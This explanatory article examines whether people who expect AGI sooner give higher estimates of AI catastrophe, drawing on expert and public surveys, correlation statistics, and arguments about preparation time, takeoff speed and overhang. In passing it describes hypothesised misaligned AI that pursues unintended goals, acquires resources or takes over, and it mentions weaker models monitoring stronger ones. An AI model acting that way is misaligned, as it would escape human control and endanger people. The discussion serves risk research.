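# Whether expecting AGI sooner predicts greater worry about AI catastrophe

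## The two beliefs and how surveys measure them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economic tasks. People who study AI disagree about when it will arrive and whether it will lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People debating AI in public tend to treat these as a single disagreement between worried people who expect AGI within a few years and unworried people who expect it to take decades.

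Among specialists, expecting AGI sooner seems to be weakly associated with greater worry about an AI catastrophe. There is little direct evidence either way for the general public, and no known experiment has tested whether changing when people expect AGI changes their worry about catastrophe itself.

Researchers can't observe either belief directly, so they have to ask people about it. The answers depend a great deal on how they ask.

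### Asking for a date

A person's timeline is the date by which they expect AGI, usually the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. A "shorter" timeline is an earlier date.

Surveys mostly measure when people expect AGI in one of two ways. With the "fixed-probabilities" wording, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of AGI to reach a given level, such as 50%. With the "fixed-years" wording, they estimate the probability of AGI by a given year. Both labels come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016 among people who publish in the main AI conferences and journals.

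In theory the two wordings are interchangeable, because a respondent with a coherent view has a curve of probability rising over time and can answer either wording from it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that, in the 2023 round, half the respondents gave the number of years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If someone answers 20% within 10 years, 45% within 20 and 75% within 40, a smooth curve through her answers crosses 50% at roughly 23 years, and an analyst can take that as her timeline even though she never named a 50% year.

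In practice, people give different answers to the two wordings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017), the paper on the first round, reports that respondents "do not treat them as logically equivalent" and that the effect appeared in every prediction question. It was still present in the 2023 round. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the 50% date was 17 years ahead for respondents who named years and 34 years ahead for those who named probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, found that timelines were 57% shorter with the fixed-probabilities wording, which asks for years. Nobody knows which wording yields the more accurate forecast, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight.

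Averaging across wordings is a reasonable way to get a headline date, but it is less helpful for testing whether the people who give early dates also give high risks. Each respondent sees only one wording, so two researchers with identical views can give dates many years apart. Because the survey assigns the wordings at random, this can't create a correlation between date and risk, but it does add noise to the dates, which pushes the measured correlation toward zero.

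Definitions shift the dates even more. The AI Impacts surveys ask some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, not what is adopted, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is the point. Other respondents are asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, although one would expect similar dates because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

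Grace and colleagues list possible explanations for the gap but say they do not know what accounts for it. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question comes after questions about specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and a request to name a job that machines would take over last, which may make people think of jobs that are hard to automate. People may also picture more physical work when they read "occupation", or may think of adoption despite the instructions. The gap was still 56 years in the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

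Surveys of the public have used a less strict definition. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 Americans about machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that their pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 under the stricter wording. GovAI's researchers doubt that the definition explains this 35-year gap, partly because the gap is so large and partly because an earlier pilot with another definition also produced early dates. But the definition they print for the pilot, which refers to "the intelligence of an average human being", is hardly stricter than the main survey's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from asking the public rather than researchers.

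Looser definitions also lead some respondents to say that AGI already exists, so they give no future date. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, giving them bands of years to choose from and defining AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. This was a small online poll, and its percentages deserve little weight. But any analyst relating timelines to worry has to either drop such respondents or enter the current year for them, which gives them the shortest timelines of all.

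### Worry, risk estimates and priority

"Concern" about AI can mean at least three things, and surveys use the word for all of them.

Worry is how concerned or afraid a person says they are on a rating scale. A risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe such as extinction or permanent loss of human control. Priority is how much attention or money a person thinks the problem should get, compared with other problems or with what it gets now.

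A person can give a low estimate of AI risk and still be very worried about it, without making it their top priority for government spending. For example, a hypothetical nurse with two small children expects AGI in 2031 and puts the chance that it kills everyone at 2%. Her risk estimate is low, but she also ticks "very worried". These answers are consistent, because a 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and her children would be among the dead if it happened. Asked what the government should spend money on, she ranks hospital staffing first and AI somewhere in the middle, because she can see what more nurses would do but doesn't know what anyone would do about AI.

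A person might expect AGI soon and think catastrophe unlikely, but still worry about it. The usual assumption is that people who expect AGI sooner are more concerned about catastrophe. She counts as evidence against this in a study that compares timelines with risk estimates, but as evidence for it in a study that compares timelines with worry. A headline saying that people with short timelines are "more concerned" could be based on either kind of study.

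Questionnaires blur these distinctions. In 2023 Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios, including deepfakes and worsening inequality, and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether someone who ticked "extreme" found the scenario especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. Respondents also rated how much concern a scenario deserves, not how worried they feel, so a calm person could still tick "extreme."

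Numerical estimates of AI risk come from survey questions that measure different things. In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions of its question. One asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another narrowed the cause to human inability to control advanced AI. The third kept the broad cause but added a deadline of 100 years. All three count disempowerment along with extinction, so a respondent who says 10% may be thinking mostly of a future in which people survive but lose power. A separate question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. It therefore measures the danger if HLMI is built, without accounting for the chance that it never is. GovAI's version for the public asked people to pick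 the single outcome they expected, so it doesn't produce a probability.

The format of the answer can also greatly affect the estimates people give. Grace and colleagues cite 2023 work by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events for comparison.

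The priority item in the AI Impacts survey measures how much respondents think society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Someone with a high risk estimate who thinks the field already has enough money will answer "about the same", and so will someone who doesn't take the subject seriously but considers it harmless.

Surveys can measure related beliefs separately. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that advanced AI will kill everyone. They used separate questions for the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues unimpeded, the respondent's confidence in that estimate, and how the problem ranks among global priorities. By contrast, the expert survey in *Why do Experts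 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) included an item on agreement with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a belief about timing, a level of worry and a theory connecting them. A person may reject the statement because they think AGI is close, or because they think even a distant AGI is worth worrying about, and the answer doesn't show which. The item is a good measure of a common attitude, but it can't show whether expecting AGI sooner goes with greater worry, because its wording already links the two.

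### Reading a correlation

When a study does measure date and concern separately, the usual summary is a correlation coefficient, written r. For each respondent the analyst takes how far their date lies from the average date and how far their risk estimate lies from the average estimate, and multiplies the two. Adding up the products and scaling the total gives

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

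where x is the date, y the risk estimate, and a bar marks an average. The scaling keeps r between −1 and +1. At either end all the points lie on a straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation.

Here, a timeline is the year in which someone expects AGI, so a negative r means that people who expect AGI sooner tend to see more risk or worry more. Some studies instead use the probability of AGI by a given year. A high probability by 2035, for example, is an early timeline, so in those studies the same relationship gives a positive r. The direction of such results is noted from here on.

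At r = −0.2, dates account for 4% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of r). If both answers follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the respondent with the earlier date will have the higher risk estimate in about 56 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50 by chance. An association this weak can be real and still be of very little use for guessing what a particular person thinks.

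r also doesn't show what caused a correlation. If a survey finds a negative correlation between expected AGI year and worry, it could have arisen in four ways.

Expecting AGI sooner may cause greater worry, which is what most people have in mind when they assume the link. To test this directly, researchers can tell randomly chosen people that AGI is close, tell others that it is far off, and compare their worry afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the date they read. Menon and Zhang ran a timeline experiment of this kind, but they measured worry about job loss. Researchers also need to ask participants when they expect AGI after reading the text, and compare their answers with the date it gave. If nobody believed the text, finding no difference in worry is only weak evidence about how worry would respond to a real change in belief.

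Worry may also make people expect AGI sooner, a case of reverse causation. The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge how risky or beneficial something is by the good or bad feeling it evokes, and a person frightened of AI might expect AGI sooner for a similar reason. Researchers could test this by running the same experiment in reverse. They would raise fear in a random half of the participants, using material that contains no information about the pace of progress, and then ask everyone what year they expect AGI.

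Alternatively, a third factor could produce both beliefs. The AI Impacts data contain a possible example. Grace notes in *FAQ*, her account of the survey's methods, that respondents who did their undergraduate study in Asia expected HLMI earlier, as a group, and also had higher median risk estimates. Pooling them with everyone else will push r in the negative direction, even if no individual's date affects their fears. Analysts can account for such a factor by comparing people within each region, but only if the survey measured it. Surveying the same people repeatedly is better, because fixed traits, such as where someone studied, can't explain why their answers changed. AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors to survey each round, so its trends describe the field and can't show how individuals change their minds.

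Finally, the correlation may come from the questions or the sample. A deadline in the risk question can create a correlation, because somebody who expects AGI in 2150 has to give a low chance of an AGI catastrophe within 100 years, however dangerous they think AGI is, while somebody who expects it in 2035 can give any number. Selection can instead weaken a real correlation. Suppose people attend an AI safety conference if they think either that AGI is close or that it is very dangerous. The attendees who expect AGI late will then mostly be people with high risk estimates, so the link between sooner and riskier will look weaker among attendees than among people in general. Grace's team tries to limit selection by inviting every author it can reach and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. Randomly varying the wording shows how much a result depends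 on phrasing, and asking the same sample a question without a deadline would show how much the deadline contributes.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Even if an experiment showed that an earlier AGI date raises worry, the correlation in an ordinary survey might still be mostly due to who answered.

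## Why an earlier date might, or might not, mean more danger

Someone who moves her expected date for AGI from 2060 to 2032 has reason to think AGI is more likely to kill people only if she also holds a belief that connects the date to the danger. The usual one is that people will be less ready for AGI if it comes early.

### Less time to prepare

Most of the preparation people have in mind is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considered artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, which he thinks further improvements to AGI would produce. He guessed that an ASI arriving in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this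 by about one percentage point, so the problem would take around 50 years to solve.

The 50% lies between McAleese's estimate of 90% or more for a world that had done no alignment work and the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* for this century, assuming serious effort on the problem. The figure of one percentage point a year assumes steady progress, though researchers may solve the easy problems first and then slow down, or speed up as more people join the field. McAleese adds that work done close to the arrival of ASI could be more useful, because researchers will then know better which kind of system they have to make safe. If so, calendar years are a poor measure of preparation, since five years of studying systems that are nearly AGI might do more good than thirty years of studying systems that turn out to be irrelevant.

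An earlier date also gives institutions less time to prepare. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, governments have adopted little AI and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. In the later worlds, researchers in cybersecurity, philosophy and other relevant fields have had eight to eighteen more years to produce something useful, and more officials and funders have noticed the problem.

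Forethought also expects a later AGI to come with a slower "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If each improvement is hard to find, both reaching AGI and progressing beyond it take longer. A slow takeoff gives people more warning. It also helps the safety methods that the note considers most viable, in which developers use weaker AI models that they trust to train and monitor stronger ones. These methods work less well when capabilities jump. The note, a rough draft published for discussion, concludes that the risk of an AI takeover is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

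### What waiting costs

The years before ASI have dangers of their own. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. The risk of a large asteroid strike, for example, grows with every year that people can't deflect one. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first ASI. It rises sharply around the event and then stops growing, because the catastrophe has either happened or been avoided. An aligned ASI could also remove many of the state risks, so a delay gives people more time to make ASI safe but also prolongs their exposure to those other risks.

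To compare the two effects, McAleese used Ord's estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. State risks of this kind total roughly 0.003% a year, about a three-hundredth of the one percentage point he expects from a year of alignment research, so on those figures humanity could wait for centuries.

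Other new technologies make delaying ASI look more dangerous. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, and adding other man-made risks, including unforeseen ones, brings the total to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned ASI that came first could help people survive these other risks, whereas if ASI came last, people would have to survive all of them without its help and then still face the risk from ASI. But McAleese points out that hurrying ASI leaves less time for alignment research.

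Spread evenly over a century, 8% comes to less than a tenth of a point a year, so on his numbers the benefit of waiting is still about twelve times the risk it adds. But he treats his one-point guess as good enough if it is right to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to dismiss asteroids, but only just accurate enough to dismiss engineered pandemics. Two contributors to the Forethought note put the added risk at a similar level. They guessed that the chance of avoiding disasters such as war and bioweapons over the next century would be two or three points lower if full automation came in 2045 instead of 2027.

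This argument concerns total risk, but surveys of "p(doom)" cover only the risk from AI. A person could accept the argument, hope for AGI by 2030 because she fears engineered pandemics, and still think early AGI is more likely than late AGI to kill everyone. Her answers would fit the usual assumption that an earlier date means more danger from AI. Breaking the link between an early date and AI catastrophe requires showing that delay makes AI itself more dangerous.

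A later ASI might be more dangerous because of a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers are cheap and plentiful before anyone has built ASI. Once one group worked out how to build it, many others could afford to do the same, including groups too small to pay for a safety team. In the worst case McAleese considers, anyone could create an ASI on a personal computer. An earlier ASI would need hardware that only a few large organisations could buy, and inspectors would know where to find those organisations.

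Early AGI is more likely to be a descendant of today's models, and Forethought counts this as a reason to think it could be safer. Developers first train these models on human writing, which gives them a good grasp of human values before anyone trains them to act on those values. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games would start without that grasp. Forethought doesn't find this reason strong enough to reverse the overall conclusion.

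### One forecaster's odds by date

Many surveys had collected estimates of when AGI will arrive and of the risk from AI, but Lifland (2022) knew of none that had measured how the risk depends on the arrival date. In *Forecasting thread*, he invited readers to estimate, for each of five periods, the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived then. His own answer, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as elifland, also gave the chance that AGI would arrive in each period. Multiplying the two chances for a period gives its contribution to his total risk estimate.

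| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 points |

The last column adds up to 50.45%, in line with the overall estimate of about 50% he started from. He described the answer as exploratory, and the odds come from very rough intuitions about how things might go well. In 10 of the 50 percentage points where people avoid catastrophe, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the date hardly matters. In another 20, researchers solve alignment through hard technical work, and he thought extra time probably helps most here. In the remaining 20, governments and companies also slow development. He was unsure whether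 a later date helps there, because the leading developers by then might not care about alignment.

So even a forecaster who thinks timing matters gives risk estimates only 20 points apart for the earliest and latest periods, and an ordinary change of mind about timing would move his overall estimate much less. A reader who accepted all of his odds but was certain that AGI would arrive in the 2030s would put the risk at 55%, less than five points above his overall estimate. Other respondents to the thread's poll gave anything from 3% to 96% for that decade. They chose to take part, so the range is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but with disagreement that large, the date when a person expects AGI would be a poor guide to their risk estimate even if everyone accepted the argument about preparation time.

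The thread also shows how hard the question is to answer. One commenter with short timelines had often said that if the people who expected AGI later were right, things would probably be fine, but the commenter's own odds of catastrophe for the late periods came out higher than expected. When someone who expects AGI much sooner is asked to suppose that it arrives in 2042, they have to imagine what delayed it, and some of the possibilities are strange. In the commenter's example, a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban, and North Korea builds AGI fifteen years later, when it is cheaper to build, the overhang is larger, and takeoff is faster.

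Forethought expects late AGI to bring a slower takeoff, but a late takeoff could also be fast. If AGI is late because it is hard to build, progress will probably stay slow afterwards. But if people held it back while computers kept improving, there may be a sudden jump when somebody stops. The danger of a late AGI therefore depends a good deal on the reason for the delay, which a survey that asks only for a year doesn't record.

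### How a deadline creates a correlation

The effect of a deadline in the risk question is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that AGI, whenever it arrives, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ana gives a 95% chance to AGI arriving by 2100, and Ben gives 50%. A survey then asks each of them for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If only AGI can cause one, and if it would do so soon after arriving, then

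P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe if AGI arrives).

Ana and Ben both see a 20% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2100, but Ana thinks AGI is more likely to arrive by then. Her answer is therefore 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, while Ben's is 0.50 × 0.20, or 10%. A survey of many people like them would show a correlation between expecting AGI sooner and seeing more risk, and a newspaper could wrongly report that people with short timelines think AI is nearly twice as dangerous. An analyst could recover the 20% by dividing each person's answer by their estimated chance of AGI by 2100, but only if the survey asked for that chance.

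The effect is large only where people disagree about whether AGI will arrive before the deadline. In a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, nobody gave a date later than 2045 for a 50% chance of AGI, so a deadline of 2100 can explain very little of the correlation there. It could explain a lot in a sample where many people expect AGI after 2100 or never.

Forecasts that compare fast and slow progress have a similar problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, meaning that AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. It was 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

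Optimists and pessimists on the panel both explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, so this is part of the reason for the fivefold gap. But the slow scenario also leaves fewer years of very powerful AI before 2100, and possibly none, so some gap would remain even if every expert thought that such AI was equally dangerous whenever it came. The effect is clearest for 2030, when the experts' figures are 0.08% for slow progress and 1% for rapid progress, because in the slow scenario nobody has very powerful AI by then. The panel was also estimating deaths, so a future in which people survive but permanently lose control wouldn't count.

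### Whether a near danger feels worse

An earlier date might make people worry more even if their estimate of the risk stays the same. A forty-year-old who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% either way can reasonably be more frightened of AGI arriving in 2035 than in 2110, when she will be dead. People also tend to give less weight to distant outcomes, which psychologists and economists call time discounting.

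Construal level theory gives a different account of nearness. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) proposes that people picture near events in concrete detail and far events abstractly, in terms of a few features that seem essential. For example, people might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of two people's love, but think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel if the wedding is tomorrow. The theory extends to other kinds of psychological distance, so events that are far away, happen to strangers or seem unlikely should also look more abstract.

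An earlier date may make AGI feel more real without making it more frightening. According to Trope and Liberman, people think about distant events more abstractly, so distance makes an event seem worse if its abstract description is worse than its details, and better if the reverse is true. "Cheating" sounds worse than looking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers, so the same act should seem worse when it is a long way off. "Human extinction" is about as bad as an abstract description can be, so expecting AGI sooner might make people less worried. Somebody who expects AGI in two years may picture a monthly subscription and an assistant that files her tax return, and feel calmer than somebody who thinks of AGI as an idea. But she may also picture her daughter's school on the day that something goes wrong, and feel much worse. The theory predicts that she will imagine AGI in more detail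 if she expects it sooner, but it doesn't predict whether those details will worry her.

Waiting can also add to fear. Trope and Liberman describe earlier research on dread, in which a delay can make a bad event seem worse because anticipating it is unpleasant. They also cite studies in which people discounted losses of money less steeply than gains. We can't assume this carries over to catastrophes, but if it does, a delay would reduce the fear of a possible disaster less than it would reduce the appeal of a possible reward.

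*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) also gives reason to doubt the theory's basic claim about time. It reports tests run in 78 laboratories, including one on time with 2,941 participants. They imagined 19 actions in either the near or the distant future and chose between a more abstract and a more concrete description of each. The distant-future group chose the abstract description 9.41 times on average, and the near-future group 9.09 times. The difference is 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment.

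Other participants rated how near the same time phrases felt and reported a clear difference, so a weak manipulation doesn't explain the result. Calderon and colleagues did not measure worry or test dates decades ahead. Expecting AGI sooner could still frighten people for some other reason, but construal level theory is not a reliable basis for predicting that it will.

Research on climate change gives a little more evidence. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025), a study of hikers affected by wildfires, reports little evidence that making climate change feel closer is enough on its own to make people do more about it, as campaigners have long hoped. It also notes that many of the findings supporting the idea are only correlations. Those studies were about action, and people can worry a great deal without acting. Experiments that give people different dates for AGI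 are a more direct test.

### Beliefs that break the link

Some people expect AGI soon and think it will be safe. They may believe that alignment is turning out to be easy, or that developers can correct mistakes as they go. If so, they would have no more reason for alarm if AGI arrived in 2030 than in 2060. A researcher at an AI company might hold this view and look forward to AGI because she expects it to cure diseases. In a survey, she would give one of the shortest timelines and one of the lowest risk estimates.

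Others think AGI is distant and deadly. The main arguments for danger don't depend on a date. McAleese summarises three of them from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: greater intelligence doesn't bring better goals, a pointless goal is easier to program than a complicated and valuable one, and an AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources. Someone can accept all three, expect AGI in 2090 and give a 70% chance of catastrophe when it comes. If she also thinks the problem needs a century of work, sixty extra years won't reassure her much.

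People who say AGI will never arrive have no date to correlate with their level of worry. Most would presumably give a risk estimate near zero, because they don't think there will be an AGI to cause a catastrophe. An analyst has to either leave them out or enter "never" as some very late year. Entering a late year creates a link between late dates and low risk, although these people might consider AGI extremely dangerous if anyone could build it. One of them might even expect governments to ban AGI permanently because it is so dangerous.

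## Surveys of AI researchers, forecasters and safety leaders

The most direct evidence on whether specialists who expect AGI sooner also see more risk comes from a small survey in February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a Centre for Effective Altruism meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees before the event. They asked for the year by which attendees saw a 50% chance of AGI, and for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

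Attendees' median forecast for AGI was 2033, and their median risk estimate was 25%. The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, so attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The risk estimates are probabilities, and the organisers published nothing on how worried attendees felt.

### What a correlation of −0.25 supports

The correlation between attendees' AGI dates and their risk estimates was r = −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in the estimates. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points. Predicting each attendee's estimate from their date would give a typical error of 23.4 points, compared with 24.2 points from guessing the average every time.

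The organisers gave no margin of error, but Fisher's method provides a rough one. It converts r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

because the sampling error of z is close to bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). For r = −0.25 and 59 people, z is −0.255 and its standard deviation is 0.134. Going 1.96 standard deviations in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval for r from about −0.48 to +0.01. The survey is therefore compatible with a moderately strong association and, just barely, with none. This calculation assumes that −0.25 is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, since the organisers don't name the type, and it treats the attendees as a random sample of some larger group, which they weren't.

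A weak correlation is also roughly what we should expect in a group like this if the argument about preparation time is right. The attendees' dates for AGI are too close together for timing to matter much compared with their other disagreements. The middle half of the dates lay between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of a little under four years. On that assumption, attendees' risk estimates were typically about 1.6 points higher for each year earlier they expected AGI. McAleese guessed that each extra year of alignment research removes one point of risk. If every attendee had applied his guess exactly, and they had disagreed about everything else as much as they do now, the correlation would have been about −0.15.

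The questions' wording probably weakened the correlation further. The risk question didn't mention AI, and one attendee said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Attendees also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another used the term only for a future in which people have lost control and few or none of their values survive.

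The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, which includes much manual work. One attendee said their dates would be one to three years earlier if only computer jobs counted. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2029 and robots competent at building work in 2035 may have to answer 2035, though her risk estimate probably depends on the 2029 date.

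The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less of their resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) was −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers describe this difference as more pronounced than the one in risk estimates. But at most 29 of the 59 can have been in the earlier group, because the median AGI date was 2033.

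The priority attendees gave to work on misaligned AI is also a poor measure of how dangerous they think it is. Forty-three of them wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. One reader of the results pointed out that some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. An attendee who assumed a fixed budget and wanted more spent on preventing dictatorship had to give another risk lower priority, even if she thought that risk was just as dangerous.

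### Who gets into the sample

Half of the Summit's attendees gave dates within a five-year span. Another reader noted that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. A narrow spread of dates weakens the correlation between date and expected danger, even if everyone connects the two in the same way.

Suppose that each additional year people expect AGI to take lowers their estimate of catastrophe risk by half a percentage point, and that their other disagreements give the estimates a standard deviation of 20 points. In a broad population, the expected dates might have a standard deviation of 20 years, which would contribute 10 points of variation. The total standard deviation would be √(10² + 20²), or 22.4 points, and the correlation between date and risk estimate would be −10/22.4, or −0.45. In a small professional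 circle whose dates have a standard deviation of four years, the dates would contribute only 2 points, and the correlation would weaken to −0.10. A survey of that circle would find almost no association, even though each year of delay lowers its members' estimates by the same half point.

The rule that decides who attends can do more damage, as in the earlier example of a conference for people who think AGI is either close or very dangerous. Take 400 people who follow AI, with a real but weak tendency for those who expect AGI sooner to see more risk:

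| | High risk estimate | Low risk estimate | Share with a high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI soon | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Expect AGI late | 80 | 120 | 40% |

With AGI dates grouped into "soon" and "late", the correlation between date and risk estimate is −0.2. The only people who stay away from the conference are the 120 who expect AGI late and give a low estimate (bottom right). Among those who come, 60% of the people who expect AGI soon give a high estimate, as do all 80 of the people who expect it late. The correlation among attendees is therefore +0.4, and a survey at the door would show that people who expect AGI later tend to give higher risk estimates. If 53 of the 120 also came, 60% of each group would give a high estimate and the correlation would disappear.

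One reader of the Summit results argued that people who think AGI is very far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that people who care mostly about the present harms of AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't go to such a meeting. Another complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, had given them memos by central figures in the same circle, and had then presented the poll as what leaders in the field think. He guessed that the invited circle represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, and that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent.

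That argument was mainly about the resource questions, but belonging to the same circle matters for the correlation too. Colleagues who talk every week may pick up a date and a risk estimate together. If people in one office settle on AGI in 2030 and a 50% risk of catastrophe, and people in another settle on 2037 and 15%, a survey of both will show a strong correlation even if nobody worked out the risk from the date.

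Other readers thought the meeting lacked the strongest advocates of some positions, including campaigners for a pause in AI development. Leaving out people who expect AGI very soon and are nearly certain of catastrophe would weaken the correlation. Without the absentees' answers, it is impossible to tell whether −0.25 is too weak or too strong for AI safety specialists in general.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

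Comparing groups from different backgrounds covers a wider range of views. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other. Eighty were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other relevant subjects.

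Hadshar and the institute reported the tournament's forecasts of AI timelines, including each group's median date for an "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it, answer questions in many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The risk estimates appear in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on a follow-up study. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

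The group with the earlier date also had the higher risk estimate, as the usual assumption would suggest. But when only two groups are compared, any two traits on which they differ will appear related. The experts also gave higher chances of extinction from nuclear weapons and from disease, though the gap was widest for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants with higher estimates for AI also tended to have higher ones for nuclear and biological threats. Expecting AGI in 2046 wouldn't obviously make someone more afraid of nuclear war, so some of the gap probably comes from a general pessimism unrelated to AI timelines.

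The difference in dates is also unreliable, because only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI. After the tournament, more participants estimated the chance of AGI by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a change just as profound. Hadshar reports 13% for the superforecasters and 20% for the AI experts. The two groups disagreed fairly little about timing compared with their eightfold disagreement about extinction.

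The 2100 deadline explains little of the eightfold gap between the two groups' extinction estimates. Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and the medians were 75% for superforecasters and 87% for AI experts. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its chance of AGI, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, gives about 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.4% for AI experts, so the experts' figure is still nearly seven times as high. This calculation is rough because only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom and the medians come from different sets of people.

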